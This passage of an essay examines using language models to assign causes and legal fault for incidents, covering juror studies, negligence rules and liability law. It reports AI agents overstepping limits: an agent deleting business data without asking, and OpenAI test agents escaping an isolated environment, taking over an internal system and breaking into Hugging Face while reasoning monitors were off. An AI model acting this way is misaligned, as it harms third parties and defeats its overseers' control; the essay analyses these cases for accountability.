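| Using a phone, judged by DeepSeek-V3, driver killed | 9 of 12 |
| Using a phone, judged by DeepSeek-V3, driver injured | 1 of 12 |

(The thesis also gives the last figure as 25%, but its totals only add up if it is 1 of 12.)

Oguz concludes that the models don't blame victims in the traditional sense but fit their analysis to what the user seems to want to hear. His evidence doesn't quite show that, because prevention and responsibility are different questions. The NTSB also answered them differently in Tempe, where it named the driver's conduct as the probable cause but addressed all its recommendations to organisations. The difference between private and delivery trips is also more than a matter of framing, because a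 delivery company is another party that may have done something wrong, and some of the delivery reports mention 16 hours of continuous work or a rush to finish on time.

The results are also worrying because both models held the company most responsible every time an exhausted driver crashed, even though the reports never describe its schedules, its rules or what its managers knew. An investigator would want to know whether the company had assigned those 16 hours or the driver had worked some of them for a competitor. The models seem to have used generalizations about delivery companies in place of these facts.

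DeepSeek's answers about phone use are easier to call a mistake. The company's conduct was the same whether the driver died or survived, but a death made DeepSeek far more likely to name the company. With only 12 answers in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference of nine answers to one is unlikely to be chance.

The ratings followed a similar pattern. Oguz divided the rating for the individual level by the sum of all six ratings. The result was 0.36 for GPT-4o on private trips and 0.20 on deliveries, and 0.31 and 0.18 for DeepSeek. Because ratings ran from 1 to 5, this ratio can't exceed 0.5, though Oguz describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. Six equal ratings would give 0.17, so the individual level got about twice an equal share on private trips and only slightly more than an equal share on deliveries, where the company usually got the highest rating. The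 models' ratings always agreed with their choice of the most responsible party, but they gave both in the same conversation, so the ratings may simply have followed from the earlier answer.

### What to give a model and what to keep

These studies support using a model for a first pass, such as suggesting codes for a large archive of reports or listing possible safeguards for an engineer to consider. In both tasks, a person can easily check each suggestion against a source and discard the bad ones. Asking about contributing factors and prevention before the main cause would help, as would allowing "not stated" as an answer when the file contains nothing about a company's conduct.

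The case for letting a model classify incidents without a check is much weaker. For the Tempe crash, the AI Incident Database's single-cause classifier would have to choose between the driver and the car's software, and either choice would leave out Uber's risk assessment. The choice would also depend on when the report appeared, because the NTSB adopted its findings 20 months after the crash and most of them were not available to a classifier working from the first week's news. A table like Ryan and colleagues', with a row for each finding and the party concerned, would suit a database better because an editor could add to it as evidence arrived.

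People still have to find the evidence. All the models in these studies read accounts that someone else had written. The Tempe investigators had video from inside the car, data from the driving system and information from Uber about its software. The NTSB can enter property, take possession of wreckage and records, question witnesses, and subpoena evidence, including personal electronic devices. Its powers are limited to transportation, so it couldn't have investigated the PocketOS deletion. Even with a better model, an investigator of that incident would need the companies' cooperation or a court order to see a full record.

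People also need to decide which explanation the evidence supports, especially when a company's own model has helped to read it. The NTSB has long faced a similar problem, because the companies involved in an accident often understand the equipment best. It lets them join an investigation as "parties" if they can supply technical staff. It excludes lawyers, anyone who represents claimants or insurers and, where practicable, people directly involved in the accident. Parties must hand over the findings of their internal reviews, and they can lose their status if they withhold information. Neither they nor other government agencies can take part in determining the probable cause. An investigator could likewise let a developer's model help decode the logs but have someone else decide the cause.

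## Using models to decide liability

Courts have to decide who pays for a harm and how much, which safety investigators avoid doing. Factual cause is only one element of an American negligence claim. The others are duty, breach, a close enough connection between the breach and the injury, and loss. If several parties were at fault, the court then divides the loss between them.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, taught their participants three of these elements as simple tests. Conduct counts as fault only if a careful person would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Participants practised on a retiree who loses $100,000 in benefits to identity theft:

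| What the retiree did | Lack of care? | But-for cause? | Foreseeable harm? | Legal fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed alive past retirement age | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stole his sister's share of a house | Yes | No | No | No |
| Put his Social Security number online | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody could have stolen his benefits if he had died young, so the but-for test alone would count his survival against him.

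The foreseeability test depends on what a reasonable observer could foresee about that kind of conduct, whatever the party actually knew. Chockler and Halpern did not specify whose beliefs their measure of blame should use. In the example of the engineer who left a token in a file, this test would replace the engineer's own 2% estimate of the risk with a careful engineer's estimate of 30%.

None of the three tests covers duty, which in American courts is usually a question for the judge. Applying all three to Railway would therefore not have settled whether PocketOS's customers could sue Railway.

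### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose someone loses $100,000, and a jury puts 20% of the fault on the victim, 30% on the company that deployed an AI system and 50% on the person who used it.

The court first considers the victim's own fault. Under *comparative negligence*, it deducts the victim's share from the damages, which leaves $80,000. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Many states compromise by denying recovery only when the victim's share reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%.

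A second set of rules determines how much the victim can collect from each defendant. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only their own share, so the deployer owes $30,000 and the user $50,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $80,000 from either. The difference matters most when one defendant can't pay, and individual users usually have less money than companies. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of fault is above a threshold.

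| Rules | Most the victim can recover | Most the deployer can owe | Victim's recovery if the user has no money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $80,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability only at 51% fault or more | $80,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
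| Contributory negligence, with either kind of liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Because of the thresholds, a small difference in assigned fault can decide whether a victim recovers anything. In a state with a 50% cut-off, a victim with $100,000 in damages can recover $51,000 if found 49% at fault, but nothing if found 50% at fault. A model that put the victim's fault at 47% on one run and 52% on the next would look fairly consistent by most measures, but the victim could recover damages only under the first result.

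### When jurors blame the AI

An AI system can't be a defendant under current tort law because it is not a legal person. The trade publication PYMNTS expects courts to ask whether the company or person that deployed an agent authorised its conduct.

Jurors don't necessarily think this way. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published an experiment with 199 Americans, all graduates. Each participant judged two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the last, which resembles the PocketOS case, an AI system deletes the data without asking anyone, and the victim, who managed the server, has ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

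In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one story. They did so in 37% to 40% of answers about the manuscript and the lost data, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, but in 10% to 16% of answers about the other two stories.

The share of fault participants gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much planning and self-control (0.12) or capacity for pain and pleasure (0.11) they saw in the AI systems they use, so those who blamed it don't seem to have been imagining a mind in it. Some applied the ordinary test of care to the AI as if it were a person. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data and the deployer none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings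 allowed it.

The researchers then told all participants that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In some answers, part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, which the researchers call *blame leakage*. Three participants gave the same division at first but different ones the second time. The last two columns show the results of applying comparative negligence and several liability to a $100,000 loss.

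| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim can recover | From the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – | – |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 | $30,000 |

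How common leakage is depends on what the AI's share ought to have done. If the deployer should have taken all of it, only A's answer is free of leakage. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI a share, or 73%. But B may simply have removed the AI and kept everyone else in proportion. For a party with share s, when the AI had a, that gives

$$s' = \frac{100\,s}{100 - a}$$

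The deployer's 40% becomes 4,000/85, or about 47%. By this second standard only C's answer leaked, and the rate falls to 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two answers had given the AI everything, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

Both standards have some basis in law. An employer who is liable for an employee's conduct takes on the employee's whole share. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's threshold for joint and several liability. Courts commonly rescale shares when a party at fault can't pay. A California court changed shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% after a third party became insolvent.

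The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people actively shift blame towards victims and users, because the 73% includes everyone who only did the arithmetic. But the arithmetic still harms the victim, because B's answer, compared with A's, costs them $2,000 outright and makes another $6,000 depend on the user's ability to pay.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money. It would not help victims when the blame shifts to them, as it did to the victim alone in 24% of the answers that blamed the AI.

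### A model that gives the AI a share

If a language model divides fault among "Railway, PocketOS, Anysphere and the agent", whoever uses its answer must still reassign the agent's share, because the agent can't pay damages. In an invented example, PocketOS sues over a loss of $100,000, and a model assigns 40% of the fault to the agent, 25% to Railway, 20% to PocketOS and 15% to Anysphere. Someone then has to decide which of the companies should bear the agent's $40,000 share, though contracts between them might change the result.

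| Who takes the agent's share | PocketOS's own share | PocketOS recovers, comparative negligence | PocketOS recovers, 50% cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anysphere, as the maker of the agent | 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| All three companies, in proportion | 33.3% | $66,700 | $66,700 |
| PocketOS, as the company the agent was working for | 60% | $40,000 | $0 |

The same attribution is therefore worth anything from nothing to $80,000. Choosing between the rows is a legal decision that the model's percentages don't help with. The last row also shows that "the deployer should absorb it" protects victims only when the deployer is someone else, and PocketOS was both the deployer and the victim.

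It would be better to ask the model to describe the agent's conduct as a fact, divide fault among legal persons only, and state which rule it used to attribute the agent's conduct to a company. The model might still divide fault badly by shifting blame towards the victim, as some jurors did. Researchers could test this by putting models through the same two rounds.

### Who answers for the agent

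There is no settled rule for that last step. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one based on the idea that whoever accepts something from another party is responsible for accepting it. He applies it along the chain:

1. The company that supplies the language model only offers text in reply to a prompt.
2. The agent acts on that text, though it could have rejected it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.
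3. An outside service receives the agent's request and is responsible for the access it allows.
4. The end user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain.

In the PocketOS case, this would assign little liability to Anthropic and a good deal to Railway and PocketOS. Burgess allows exceptions for serious bugs and negligent policies. He also suggests that where nobody can trace a decision to a person, societies could hold the agent itself responsible, perhaps treating it first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as an individual. The 40% could then formally be assigned to the agent, but an agent with no money could not compensate the victim.

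Burgess's rule is also hard on a customer who didn't understand what was on offer. An article in Lawfare argues that users should be more accountable when they are better able to make an informed decision about deployment, and that developers should therefore tell them about a system's limits. On this view, it matters a lot that Railway's token page didn't make the options obvious.

American claimants can already frame such arguments as negligence or failure to warn. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the example of an agent that breaks into other companies' systems when its vendor never warned customers of that risk. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. But Rossini (2026)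 argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for model developers.

Legislators have dealt with parts of the problem. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. But the provision covers only claims under the state's discrimination law over "consequential decisions" that an automated system materially influenced, so it would not cover a claim over a deleted database.

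The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, and two companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. However, the rules compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on other law.

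### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given the agents hard hacking exercises in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway, and some searched other companies' systems for answers to the exercises. In August, the news site CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. A US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened inquiries.

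These investigators face a problem similar to the jurors', because the obvious culprit is an AI agent, which nobody can sue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' behaviour "misaligned" and describes the incident as a warning that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The company also admits that it had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, and that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

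Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the first half of that account. They argue that a model's outputs are the result of human decisions, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They begin with what OpenAI's staff did:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
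| --- | --- |
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, and does not shut it down |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the tests and advise that stopping them is not required |
| 5–7 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken over an internal system; OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
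| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops the last copy still running |

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls talk of autonomy a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI absolve itself while advertising how powerful its models are. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

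In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom disagrees with Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who said that the models had no agenda of their own and were only pursuing the objective people had set. Haggstrom accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but finds the conclusion "deeply misleading", because a system that pursues a given objective by any available means is exactly what AI safety researchers have long warned about. He argues that saying "it didn't go rogue" should not reassure people. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

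Part of this disagreement is over the word "rogue". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond, who would reserve the word for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the agents misbehaved but did not go rogue.

The rest of the disagreement matters less for negligence than either side suggests. If a dog has got out twice and its owner leaves the gate open again, it is no defence that nobody told the dog to bite. But to judge the owner, a court has to know what the dog did the first two times. Similarly, OpenAI can be right that no human directed the break-in and still be liable for it, if people there had enough warning. Whether they did depends on what the agents had already done by 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, so deciding liability requires a detailed description of the agents' behaviour.

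OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This may explain the decision to resume, but it is a weaker legal defence because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

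Repairing the system requires describing both what the agents did and what management decided. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. It is therefore changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which an investigator who looked only at management decisions would have had no reason to recommend. OpenAI has also changed its rules on monitoring and escalation. Monitors had been absent and escalation slow, and an investigation of the agents alone would have missed both problems.

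A model that reads about these repairs could treat them as evidence of negligence, which a court would not allow. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars this use of later safety measures so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The rule would stop PocketOS from using Railway's new 48-hour window to prove that the old API was negligently designed. Anyone using a model to predict liability should remove such facts from the file or, less safely, tell the model to ignore them.

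The public record may also bias a model towards blaming the agents. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues note that nearly everything known about the incident comes from four sources, two of them OpenAI's own. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour, but their report does not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation worked. A model working from these documents would therefore have independent evidence about the agents but would rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. If the model was one of OpenAI's, its measured partiality towards its maker would be a further reason to doubt its judgement.

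### Testing a model against verdicts

The obvious test of a model's legal judgment is to give it the evidence from decided cases and compare the percentages of fault it assigns with those assigned by juries, judges or insurance adjusters. None of the experiments described so far did this. *The Generative Reasonable Person* compared models with laypeople on whether someone had been negligent. Suttle and Lillis used real appeals, but they measured how easily arguments sway a model.

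Jury verdicts would be an awkward standard for checking models' judgments about AI incidents. Juries can't assign fault to an AI system, so a verdict doesn't show how much they blamed it or which parties were assigned that blame instead. A jury's percentages may also depend on how they affect the victim's compensation. A 2012 study by Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so bars compensation than in states with no cut-off.

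Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this in a third round by teaching some participants a rule with a threshold and showing them a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars as they typed. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had learned rules without one. Across the four rules tested, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a result that favoured the victim by an average of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

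The few that did cross a threshold didn't mention the money in their explanations. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for joint and several liability, on the assumption that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though the story contained no such promise.

The researchers infer that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. That is probably right in general, but the estimate for the 51% rule ranges from a 1.3-point fall to a 14.9-point rise, so the effect could still be large enough to matter.

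A model trained or scored on verdicts could learn the same habit and give equally innocent-sounding reasons. It is safer to leave the state's rule and the sum at stake out of the prompt, ask the model to divide the fault, and then apply the rule with a calculator.

### Where a model's answer could enter a case

Most disputes never reach a jury, so a model's answer could affect a payment long before a court sees it. An insurer might ask a model to read a claim and propose how to divide liability. Models are easiest to use at this stage, but their errors are also hardest to notice, because nobody cross-examines the model and the claimant may never learn that it was involved. Claim files also often lack detail. The models in Oguz's study held delivery companies responsible for exhausted drivers without any facts about the companies' schedules. A list of the missing facts would be more useful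 to an adjuster than a percentage.

A party could offer a model's analysis in court through an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party to show that the expert's opinion is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Tests with known faults are useful because they measure a method's error rate. At current error rates, courts would often reject the evidence. On natural failures, the best methods identify the wrong step about half the time or more, while a civil claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not. Courts would be much more likely to accept evidence that the expert can check without the model, such as a log entry the model helped to find. Percentages of fault may be excluded for a different reason, which is that courts generally don't let experts tell a jury what legal conclusion to reach.

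A party might try to avoid these questions by offering the model's output without an expert. In August 2025, the committee that oversees the federal court rules sought comment on a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony. Under the usual rulemaking procedure, it could not take effect before December 2027. Until then, judges have to use the existing rules on relevance, authenticity and unfair prejudice.

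Settlement is different because the parties are trying to predict what a jury would do, so a model only has to match human judgments. But a single predicted share isn't enough. Suppose a model thinks a jury is equally likely to put the victim of a $100,000 loss at 40% or at 56%. Under plain comparative negligence, the claim is worth

$$0.5 \times \$60{,}000 + 0.5 \times \$44{,}000 = \$52{,}000$$

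on average, which is also what the average share of 48% would suggest. In a state with a 50% cut-off, the second outcome pays nothing, so the claim is worth only 0.5 × $60,000 = $30,000. A lawyer who used the average share would overvalue it by $22,000. What the lawyer needs from the model is a calibrated range of outcomes.

A judge who sits without a jury has to find the facts and explain the decision, partly so that the loser can appeal. A model could write fluent reasons for any verdict. The juror who gave the same reasons for 50% as for 49% shows that a plausible explanation can reveal little about the number it supports. A judge who relied on a model's draft would have to check every factual claim against the evidence and decide independently what each party owed the victim, which is most of the work of judging the case.
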